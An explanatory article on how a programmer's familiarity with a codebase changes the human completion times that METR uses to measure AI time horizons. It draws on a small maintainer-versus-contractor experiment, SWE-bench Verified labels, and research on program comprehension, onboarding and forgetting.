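# How familiarity with a codebase changes the human times used to measure AI

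## How human working time became a measure of AI capability

Evaluators often describe an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. But someone who has worked on a piece of software before can often repair it much faster than an equally able programmer who is seeing it for the first time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed different people on the same small repairs to their own organisation's code. One fix took an insider 5 minutes and a hired outsider 81 minutes. An AI system that makes the same fix has therefore completed either a 5-minute task or an 81-minute task, depending on whose time the evaluators use.

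Programmers keep a project's code, called the *codebase*, in a *repository*, together with a record of past changes. A user or developer who finds a fault or wants something added describes it in an *issue*. Someone then proposes a change to the code in a *pull request* (PR), which other developers review before merging it into the project. A *maintainer* is a developer who looks after a repository and has worked on it before. In the experiments on AI measurement, a *contractor* is a skilled outsider whom researchers hire to attempt tasks and who has not worked on the code before. The 5-minute time is a maintainer's, and the 81-minute time is a contractor's.

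### Why evaluators measure difficulty in human time

The timings come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers wanted a scale that would stay useful over many years of progress, which ordinary benchmarks do not provide. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, METR researcher David Rein described what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the scores are near the maximum and no longer distinguish one model from another. Researchers then build a harder benchmark. But scores on a 2017 test and a 2025 test have no common unit, so any comparison depends on impressions of how much harder the newer test is.

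Human working time puts very different tasks on one scale, from the simple language questions common in the 2010s, which take a person a few seconds, to difficult software jobs that take hours. Richard Ngo proposed describing AI capabilities this way in 2023, and Kwa and colleagues later turned the idea into a measurement. They also found that human time is a fairly good predictor of how difficult a task is for models. When they regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, R² was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that human time accounted for all the variation.

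Rein had a further reason for using time, which bears on familiarity. Models could by then solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but they still often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how rare the necessary skill is would miss that weakness. METR therefore tries to factor out expertise by timing people who already have the skills a task requires and would do such work in ordinary life. Times from a random sample of people would mean little. Rein suggested, with some caution, that the resulting times may be closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires.

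Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that measuring tasks by human time understates real differences in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, about as long as a simple differential equation takes someone who knows how to solve it, but the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that difficulty for people is a separate and important dimension, and said the time horizon is meant to capture something else.

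Unfamiliar code complicates the measurement of human working time. METR hires experienced programmers, so its times exclude their years of general training. But a contractor may spend an hour of the timed attempt learning how a particular repository fits together, which a maintainer would have learned long before.

### From stopwatch to time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. One collection, written for the study, has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a short program of typed commands). Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks that take from 1 minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. One task in the middle of the range takes 56 minutes and requires the person to write a script that converts data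 from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

METR then hired people to attempt the tasks and recorded how long they took. It calls them *baseliners* because their results are the human baseline for comparison with the AI. They were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR tells them to finish as quickly as they can.

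Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the one-step tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The team had no baselines for 21 of the HCAST tasks and relied on researchers' estimates.

METR combines the successful completion times for a task into a single number by taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 10, 40 and 160 minutes. The product is 64,000, and its cube root is 40, so the task counts as a 40-minute task. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes, pulled up by the slowest person. Rein explains that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it does not want one slow attempt to dominate. If a fourth baseliner gave up after five hours, METR would leave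 that attempt out of the calculation.

Next comes the AI. An *agent* is an AI model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and see the results. In the original study each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, they set a pass mark at a level that represents human performance. They then fitted a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the human time:

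p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, the geometric mean just described. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives *h* and β separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, the bracket is zero whatever the value of β, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. So *h* is the human task time at which the agent's predicted success rate is one half, which is called its 50% time horizon.

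The remaining quantity, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the model uses natural logarithms, a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with that β and a two-hour 50% horizon would have a predicted success rate of 80% on 24-minute tasks and 20% on 10-hour tasks.

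Time horizons are commonly misread in two ways. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

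The formula also assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

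The fit also treats each human time as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gap between contractors and maintainers is much larger, at 5 to 18 times in METR's small experiment.

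### Whose two hours

The baseliners are skilled in their field, but they start each task without *context*, the information that experienced insiders use on a task and that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. METR lists previous conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing codebase as examples. A maintainer may remember, for instance, why a colleague wrote a function in an odd way two years ago, which general programming skill would not tell an outsider.

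METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria, so that neither the person nor the AI agent depends on outside knowledge. Most real work requires more context. METR uses "2-hour task" to mean one that a person with little or no prior context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor", could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so METR expects its task times to overestimate how long experts would take on equivalent work in their own jobs. For the same reason, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee gets done in a day.

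The contractor's time correctly measures how long the work takes a newcomer, but readers are mistaken if they treat it as the time an insider would need.

### Where the measurement stood in November 2026

In the original paper, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days). In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

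Soon that set was nearly too easy for the models as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set had few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

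METR published its next update on November 20, 2026, with a new task suite that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence on the abilities that could speed up AI research and conclude that these are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the main figures, citing the news outlet The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

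The 2025 paper used one working month, 167 hours, as the threshold for its forecast, partly because new hires begin to complete their onboarding around then. Its central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. A 167-hour horizon is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

The update also contains open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on real work assigned by its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also relays a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal company data. Naam put the horizon on real work, at an 80% success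 rate, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolation from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Missing context may explain some of that gap, as may the difference between work that a program can check and work that a colleague has to judge, but the comparison does not separate the two.

The longest time horizons now depend less on measured human times than the early ones did. Faisal notes that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Anyone who estimates that a job would take a week has to imagine someone doing it, and the estimate may be very different for a newcomer than for someone who has maintained the code for years.

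## How much faster maintainers were on the same issues

The 5-minute and 81-minute times come from a small experiment that METR ran to check its main results against everyday work. Kwa and colleagues gave agents built on three AI models five issues from one of METR's internal repositories, all of them work that METR's own staff had needed done. They also had contractors attempt some of the issues and compared their times with the maintainers'. The experiment was mainly a test of the agents, which may explain why the human comparison is so small.

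### Six tasks, four comparisons

The task names identify the repository as eval-analysis-public. METR has published code under the same name for reproducing the figures in its time-horizon paper, so the maintainers probably included people who had written that analysis. The researchers split issue 9, which described two unrelated pieces of work, into separate tasks, for a total of six. Scorers read each solution as if it were a pull request and gave it a mark between 0 and 1, whereas a program marks the solutions in METR's main collections.

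| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's mark | Contractor's time ÷ maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.65 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 | no time | – | – |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 | 69 (slight variant of the task) | 1 | 13.8 |
| Issue 10 | 20 | no time | – | – |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Issue 11 has the largest ratio and was the easiest of the six for the maintainers. It asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A comment is a note to human readers that the computer ignores, so nobody had to change how the program behaved. But writing a useful comment requires knowing what the code is for. A maintainer finished in 5 minutes, or about half a minute per file. The contractor spent more than nine minutes per file, and the work scored only 0.75.

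Another task concerned a data pipeline, a series of programs that each work on the results of the one before. The fix was to add a missing step that creates the folder for one program's plots. This was probably the second part of Issue 9, the only task on which some of the AI agents did consistently well. If so, it took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 69. The fix is tiny, so the contractor must have spent most of the time on something other than typing it.

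### How large the gap is

The "5 to 18 times" range comes from the four ratios in the table, whose geometric mean is about 12. In total, the contractors took 356 minutes and the maintainers took 35, a ratio of about 10. This ratio is lower because Issue 8, which has the smallest ratio, accounts for 20 of the maintainers' 35 minutes. The geometric mean is the better guide to a typical issue, while the ratio of totals is more useful to a manager deciding who should do this batch of work.

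Neither figure is precise. All six maintainer times are multiples of five, while the contractors' times are numbers like 81 and 113, which suggests that somebody rounded the maintainers' times or estimated them afterwards. Rounding can change the ratio a lot when the job is this short. If the maintainer needed 3 minutes for Issue 11 rather than 5, the contractor took 31 times as long, and if the maintainer needed 7, the ratio is about 13. Kwa and colleagues write that the issue took maintainers less than five minutes, so 18.6 is more likely to be too low than too high. Changing all three of the 5-minute times to 3 minutes would raise the geometric mean to about 18, and changing them to 7 would lower it to just under 10.

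The two groups' work also differed in quality. The contractor on Issue 8 spent 113 minutes on a solution that scored 0.25 and would have needed more time to bring it up to standard, so the ratio of 5.65 understates the gap for a finished job. METR usually leaves out failed attempts and would probably have excluded this one. Counting only solutions with full marks leaves ratios of 16.2 and 13.8, and the contractor behind the 13.8 worked on a slightly different version of the task. Issue 1 is therefore the only case in which a contractor fully solved the same task as a maintainer.

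A contractor's time for the first part of Issue 9 would have been especially useful, because that part took a maintainer 235 minutes, about four fifths of all the maintainer time in the experiment. Without it, the evidence covers only jobs that a maintainer finishes in 20 minutes or less, so we can't tell whether familiarity saves a fixed number of minutes or a fixed share of the work.

With only four ratios, chance alone makes the typical ratio uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the logarithms of the ratios, runs from about 5 to about 29. Even a ratio of 5 is a large gap. But the calculation treats the four issues as a random sample of software work, and they all come from one research repository.

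### What else could explain it

Familiarity with the code is the obvious reason for the gap, but the maintainers may also have written the faulty code themselves, or the issue describing it. Someone who reports a missing folder has usually worked out what is wrong already, and if the clock starts after that, the 5 minutes covers only the repair. A contractor has to diagnose the problem during the timed attempt. Having already diagnosed the problem is still an advantage of being an insider, but a narrower one than knowing the codebase in general. A maintainer might be a good deal slower on an unfamiliar issue in code a colleague had written.

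Skill may also account for some of the gap. METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its baseliners. If METR's own staff work twice as fast as its contractors on any code, familiarity explains only a factor of six in a 12-fold gap. Some of the contractors also did not know the tools and statistical methods that the repository relies on, which a different outsider might have known. To separate skill from familiarity, researchers would have to time the METR staff on code new to them, or time the same contractors again after they had worked in the repository for a few weeks.

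Contractors also vary in speed. According to METR, baseliners' times on its tasks vary so much that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the task times by about 25%. The experiment has only one contractor time per issue, so an unusually slow or fast contractor would shift that issue's ratio.

These doubts are more about the size of the gap than whether it exists. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, thinks METR drew too weak a conclusion from the experiment. The post argues that most software development needs a lot of context, so anyone who wants to know when AI will automate programming should compare AI with people who have that context. It says METR should use tasks that need as much context as ordinary jobs do, and baseliners who already have it. The argument needs only a large gap, and either 6 or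 18 would be large enough, so the rounding and the partial marks do little to weaken it. A smaller gap on longer jobs, which make up much of a programmer's week, would weaken it more, but the experiment has no comparison for those jobs.

### Reviewing the solutions

When METR had both contractors and maintainers score submissions, contractors averaged 8 minutes per submission and maintainers 3.5. Contractors therefore took a little over twice as long, a much smaller gap than in resolving the issues. A likely reason is that a reviewer starts with a proposed change and the list of files it touches, and does not have to search the repository for the code to change.

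The maintainers' marks were also far more consistent with one another than the contractors' were. Kwa and colleagues report correlations of 88–91% between maintainers and 50–60% between contractors. A correlation measures how closely two people's marks rise and fall together, not how often they match, so it can be perfect even if one person always marks lower. Squaring these figures shows that one maintainer's marks account for roughly 80% of the variation in another's, while one contractor's account for only 25–36%. So one outsider's opinion of whether a repair is good enough is a weak guide to another's.

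Maintainers are not perfectly reliable judges either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three well-known open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know which submissions these were, and they approved only about 68% of them. But on average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about minor flaws. The contractor's 0.75 on Issue 11 could also reflect minor flaws, but a mark of 0.25 is too low for that.

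Review time also limits what anyone gains by handing over a small job. Suppose a maintainer could do a job in 5 minutes, but gives it to someone else and spends 3.5 minutes checking the result. If the result is bad, the maintainer then does the job after all. With a probability *p* that the result is good, the maintainer's expected time is

3.5 + 5(1 − *p*) minutes,

which is less than 5 minutes only if *p* is above 0.7. At best, with a perfect helper, the maintainer saves a minute and a half. The real threshold for an easy issue is probably lower, because 3.5 minutes is an average over all the submissions and the scorers got through the easier issues much faster. Kwa and colleagues collected the scoring times for this purpose, since an AI agent is worth using on such work only if running it and checking its output cost less than a maintainer's own time.

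### A check on public code

Kwa and colleagues made one other comparison of outsiders' times with an insider-like standard. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI released in August 2024 that consists of 500 repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three developers examining each task, and OpenAI selected the 500 from those that passed. The developers also estimated how long each repair would take.

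OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked annotators to estimate how long an issue would take an experienced engineer who had had "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase", and who would therefore know it better than a newcomer but less well than a maintainer. The estimate covers understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code, but not the hours of familiarisation. Annotators chose between under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and more than 4 hours.

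The annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, counted the lines of code that the original developers had changed. The average was 5 lines for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 for those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 for those between 1 and 4 hours. The estimates therefore seem to rank the tasks sensibly, but nobody had timed an engineer to check the times themselves.

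METR's baseliners made seven attempts at six of the tasks. Four of the tasks were labelled as taking under 15 minutes. Baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on these, so only one finished within the labelled time. The other two tasks were labelled as taking 1 to 4 hours, and baseliners took between 2 and 3 hours, which is within the range.

To compare these times with the labels, Kwa and colleagues converted each range to the geometric mean of its two ends, so a range of 1 to 4 hours became 120 minutes. For the shortest tasks they assumed 3.9 minutes, which corresponds to a range of 1 to 15 minutes. The geometric mean of the baseliners' four measured times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. But much of that factor comes from the choice of 1 minute as the lower end. If the labels are correct, these tasks would take a prepared engineer at most 15 minutes, so the baseliners'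 typical time was at least 2.2 times as long.

Familiarity could still have saved a lot of time on the longer tasks, even though they fit their labels, because a range of 1 to 4 hours is so wide. An engineer who knew the code might have finished in an hour and a quarter where the baseliner took two and a half hours, and both times would match the label.

The labels could also be wrong. The instructions required annotators to study the accepted repair and its tests before estimating the time, and a problem tends to look easier to someone who has just read the answer. OpenAI also cautioned that the estimates assume an engineer who can work out the solution, and it expected typical engineers to fail some of the tasks. If the annotators were too optimistic, even an engineer with a few hours' preparation would often have needed more than 15 minutes, and the baseliners' lack of preparation would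 explain less of the excess.

Brand and Denain object that six tasks are about 1% of the benchmark, too few for strong conclusions, and that METR does not specify how well its engineers knew the repositories. Kwa and colleagues refer to the difficulty of these issues for a baseliner "without context", which suggests that the engineers were new to the code. But the projects include Django, a framework for building websites, and matplotlib, a plotting library, and many professional Python programmers have used one or the other for years. Using a library is different from maintaining it, but it teaches a person what the code is supposed to do, an advantage that outsiders to METR's private repository did not have.

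OpenAI has since stopped reporting AI scores on the benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company explains that the scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This problem affects the AI scores but not the human times.

Across the two experiments, METR's contractors, who were unfamiliar with the code, attempted eight repairs that a maintainer did in 20 minutes or less, or that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes. Six took the contractor more than an hour. The other two, both in public projects, took 8 and 26 minutes.

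### Later studies

A brief search found no later study that times insiders and outsiders on the same issues. METR ran a related trial in 2025 with insiders alone. According to the trial's summary, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Because all of them knew their repositories, the trial doesn't show how long a newcomer would have needed. It does give a reason to be careful with remembered or estimated times, because the developers believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster.

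The 2026 study of SWE-bench pull requests came closer to supplying the missing comparison. METR asked the maintainers who reviewed each submission how long they would need to write a proper version of the change from scratch. Its report does not include their answers, and its calculation of AI time horizons uses the original SWE-bench labels. The answers would show whether maintainers agree with annotators who had studied the projects only to label them. But the answers would still be estimates, and a direct comparison would require timing maintainers and contractors on the same repairs.

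## What maintainers have learned that contractors have not

Maintainers have several kinds of knowledge that save time at different points in a repair. Kwa and colleagues illustrate their definition of context with a maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from past bugs in the same software, finds the faulty code quickly, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. A maintainer usually also knows which parts of the code depend on which, how to set up the project's tools, its developers' unwritten conventions, why they designed things as they did, and whom to ask.

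### One repair, step by step

Issue 1, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, shows where this knowledge could save time. It consists of an error message from a plotting program, which stopped with "No such file or directory" when it tried to save a picture in the folder plots/logistic_individual. The most likely cause is that nothing had created the folder. If so, the missing-folder repair that AI agents managed consistently may have been Issue 1 rather than the second part of Issue 9. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 81 minutes, but any programmer would have to go through much the same steps.

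The programmer first has to get the project running and see the error happen. The error message includes "failed to reproduce", a phrase from DVC (Data Version Control), which is a tool that stores the steps of a data analysis and reruns those whose inputs have changed. METR's contractors asked questions such as "what is DVC?". A maintainer already has a working copy of the project, but someone who has never used DVC must find out what it does, install it and fetch the data before starting on the bug.

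The next step is diagnosis. The message is slightly misleading because it names a picture file that the program was about to create, when the actual problem is that the folder is missing. An experienced Python programmer would probably realise this in anybody's code. Knowledge of past bugs helps more with working out why the folder is missing. Git, which most projects use to store the history of their code, does not record empty folders, so a folder can exist on one developer's machine and be absent from everyone else's copy. A maintainer who has met this problem elsewhere in the pipeline may recognise it at once.

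Even an outsider can easily find the code here, because the message names the program that failed. Working out what depends on that program is harder, because the name of the failed step suggests that it runs for several versions of the analysis. A contractor has to check that a change will not break the other versions.

Next, the programmer has to choose a fix. Adding the new line to the plotting program, to the DVC instructions that start it, or to a script that prepares all the folders would stop the error. A maintainer knows which of these the rest of the project uses and whether there was a reason for it. A contractor can learn the convention by reading the neighbouring steps, but the reason may exist only in somebody's memory, and the contractor may not know whom to ask. The maintainer can also judge whether to repair this one step or check all the others for the same fault.

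Finally, the programmer tests the change. A maintainer may know that rerunning one step is enough, while a cautious contractor reruns the whole pipeline and waits.

Issue 8 requires much more knowledge of the project. Apart from the title, its description is one sentence, to the effect that the "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping means drawing many random samples from the data to see how much a result varies. The contractors also asked "what is bootstrapping again?", but a textbook answer would not have been enough. METR's analysis draws random families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then individual attempts, which it calls runs. It also gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families do not dominate. A task in a family of four counts half as much as a task in a family of its own. Someone unaware of these weights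 cannot tell from the issue what needs reweighting, or why. That may be why the contractor only partly solved it.

The word "again" in the question about bootstrapping suggests that the contractor had once known the method. Such forgetting slows people down even on tasks that need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding. But forgetting explains little of the gap between contractors and maintainers. If recall takes a quarter of a contractor's time and a maintainer skips it, the maintainer is only 1.33 times as fast. To be 12 times as fast just by skipping steps, a maintainer would have to skip steps that take up about 92% of the contractor's time.

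In the recordings, people also spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A maintainer fixing an issue in the ordinary way has no such overhead. But three quarters of 15 minutes is about 11 minutes, and the contractors took 69 to 113 minutes on the repository's issues, so most of their extra time must have gone on the work itself.

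### Knowledge that documentation leaves out

Better documentation would help with some of these steps, though perhaps not with the reasons behind a design. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programming mainly produces an understanding in the programmers' minds, which Naur calls a theory, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. A programmer with this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought that programmers could not write all of this down, because deciding how to make a change depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no list of rules can capture such resemblances.

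Naur, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, based this on two cases. In one, a team had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second team set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second team had the full code, notes on the design and personal advice from the first team. Even so, in several major instances it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first team spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first team's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

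The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups, who ran particular installations and had both documentation and guidance, regularly had problems that the first group solved easily.

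These are anecdotes and don't include completion times. They fall well short of supporting Naur's strongest conclusion, that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. The contractor's full marks on Issue 1 also show that a small repair doesn't require the whole theory. But the compiler case suggests that an outsider's change can work correctly and still fit the program badly, and the contractor's partial mark on Issue 8 may be an example. A bad fit creates extra work for whoever changes the code next, so comparisons of completion times don't include that work.

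Some later research supports a weaker version of Naur's view. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers, then ran a survey to check the interview findings. They argue that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding pieces of code. If so, a contractor may understand each file and still be slow to see how a change in one affects another.

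### How much of the work is understanding

Developers spend surprisingly little of their time changing code. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers for two weeks. The developers worked on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies, and the recordings cover 3,148 working hours across all the applications they used. Software then sorted the time into categories:

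| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Comprehension (reading code, documents and web pages, inspecting a program's output) | 57.6% |
| Navigation (moving through code and pages, searching) | 24.0% |
| Editing code | 5.0% |
| Other | 13.4% |

If familiarity removed all comprehension and navigation, the work would take 18.4% as long, making the developer 5.4 times as fast. That roughly equals the smallest of METR's four ratios. But the developers in the study were mostly insiders working on their own projects, so maintainers evidently spend much of their time on comprehension too. Outsiders probably spend a larger share, so familiarity could speed them up more. The study provides little evidence on this because it did not focus on newcomers. Xia and colleagues removed one new team member's data as an outlier because he had worked 96 hours in two weeks to get to know the project.

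Estimates of the share of time developers spend understanding code also depend on the setting and on what researchers count. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Ko and colleagues in which ten people, mostly students, spent about 35% of their time understanding the program. They also cite a study that followed 18 developers inside their programming software, where the figure was 70%.

Not all of this comprehension is about the project. Nearly half of it took place in web browsers. When the researchers classified 3,000 of the pages developers had visited, about 43% were searches for solutions to technical problems. Much of that information is about general tools and languages, which a developer might need on any project.

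To find out what makes code slow to understand, Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Missing or inadequate comments played a part in 46% of them, missing or unclear documents in 40%, and meaningless names in 38%. In one program, a developer had named five similar objects br1 to br5, and readers kept going back to check which was which. In 30 of the sessions, the developer eventually added comments.

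METR's Issue 11 required this kind of work and took a contractor 93 minutes. The gap between contractors and maintainers therefore probably depends on the repository. Clear names and full comments should narrow it, since an outsider can learn from them some of what a maintainer would remember.

### Learning a project

A contractor can learn what one issue requires in an hour or two, but learning the project takes much longer. In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects and described what the newcomers had to learn as a landscape with many features besides the code.

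A larger study at Microsoft, *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, shows the order in which newcomers catch up. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues analysed the code changes of new employees in eight product groups with several thousand developers, and received survey answers from 411 recent hires. They measured how long new hires took to match the median existing employee in the number of changes submitted, lines changed and files changed. Microsoft's actual times are confidential, so the results are percentages of the longest time observed. Depending on the product group, new hires took 32–45% of that time to catch up in changes submitted, 45–81% in lines changed, and 68–100% in files changed.

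Newcomers therefore seem to make frequent changes well before they can make changes that span several files. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to the broader understanding of the task that changing several files requires. Managers may also give newcomers small, contained jobs, which would produce the same pattern. But if the explanation is right, knowledge of how the parts depend on one another takes longest to acquire, and a contractor on a short assignment will have hardly any of it.

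Some of a newcomer's delay has nothing to do with understanding code. In the survey, new hires said that waiting for access and permissions held up their first contribution, and many complained about how long it took to set up their machines. Two thirds said poor documentation slowed them down. New hires also said that having a mentor and asking plenty of questions helped. Knowing whom to ask may therefore substitute for much of the other knowledge.

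### Practice and its limits

Psychologists often describe improvement with practice by a power law:

T(n) = T(1)·n^(−b)

T(n) is the time a person takes on the *n*th attempt at a task, T(1) is the time on the first, and *b* sets how fast the person improves. Suppose the first attempt takes 80 minutes and *b* is 0.32. The second attempt then takes 80 × 2^(−0.32), or about 64 minutes. The fourth takes about 51 minutes and the eighth about 41. Each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about 20%, so the time falls most over the first few attempts.

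At that rate, a person would need more than 5,000 repetitions to get from 80 minutes down to 5. Someone who improved by 30% each time their repetitions doubled would still need about 220. Ordinary practice of this kind therefore probably does not explain a maintainer's 5-minute repair.

The power law fits software work badly because developers rarely repeat a task. Two bugs in the same repository may involve the same tools and some of the same files, but each needs its own diagnosis. Time savings also come in jumps, whereas the power law predicts a gradual decline. Someone who has installed DVC and learned how the project uses it can skip nearly all of that work next time. The law also predicts that times will keep falling towards zero, but a test that takes two minutes to run still takes two minutes on the hundredth repair. It suits routine jobs better, such as reviewing dozens of similar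 submissions.

Nor does the formula allow for forgetting. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), asked open-source developers to choose a file they had worked on and rate how well they still knew it, without looking at it first. They invited 722 developers from ten projects and analysed 60 responses. To describe the results, they used a forgetting curve from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

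R = e^(−t/s)

Here *R* is the share of knowledge that remains after *t* days, and *s* is the strength of the memory. Among the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day, the median *s* was 65. On that curve, half the knowledge is gone after 45 days and three quarters after 90.

Developers were more familiar with files they had changed on more days (a correlation of 0.67) and files in which they had written a larger share of the current lines (0.55). Keeping track of other people's changes to a file had almost no correlation with familiarity (0.04), which suggests that people learn code by working on it rather than by following what others do. Familiarity may also lead to more changes, because a team is likely to give work on a file to someone who already knows it.

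These are people's own ratings, and nobody tested whether a developer who claimed to remember half a file could repair it faster than someone new to it. The study may also underestimate forgetting, because Krüger and colleagues excluded people who badly misjudged the length of their file or the date they last changed it. The concern was that these people had the wrong file in mind, but some may have forgotten the right one.

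Even so, the result makes a maintainer's time harder to define, because a developer who wrote part of a project two years ago and one who changed it yesterday both count as maintainers, but the first may now be little faster than a contractor. METR's maintainers were fixing recent issues in a repository their organisation was using, so they were probably near the high end of familiarity.

### Skill, selection and authorship

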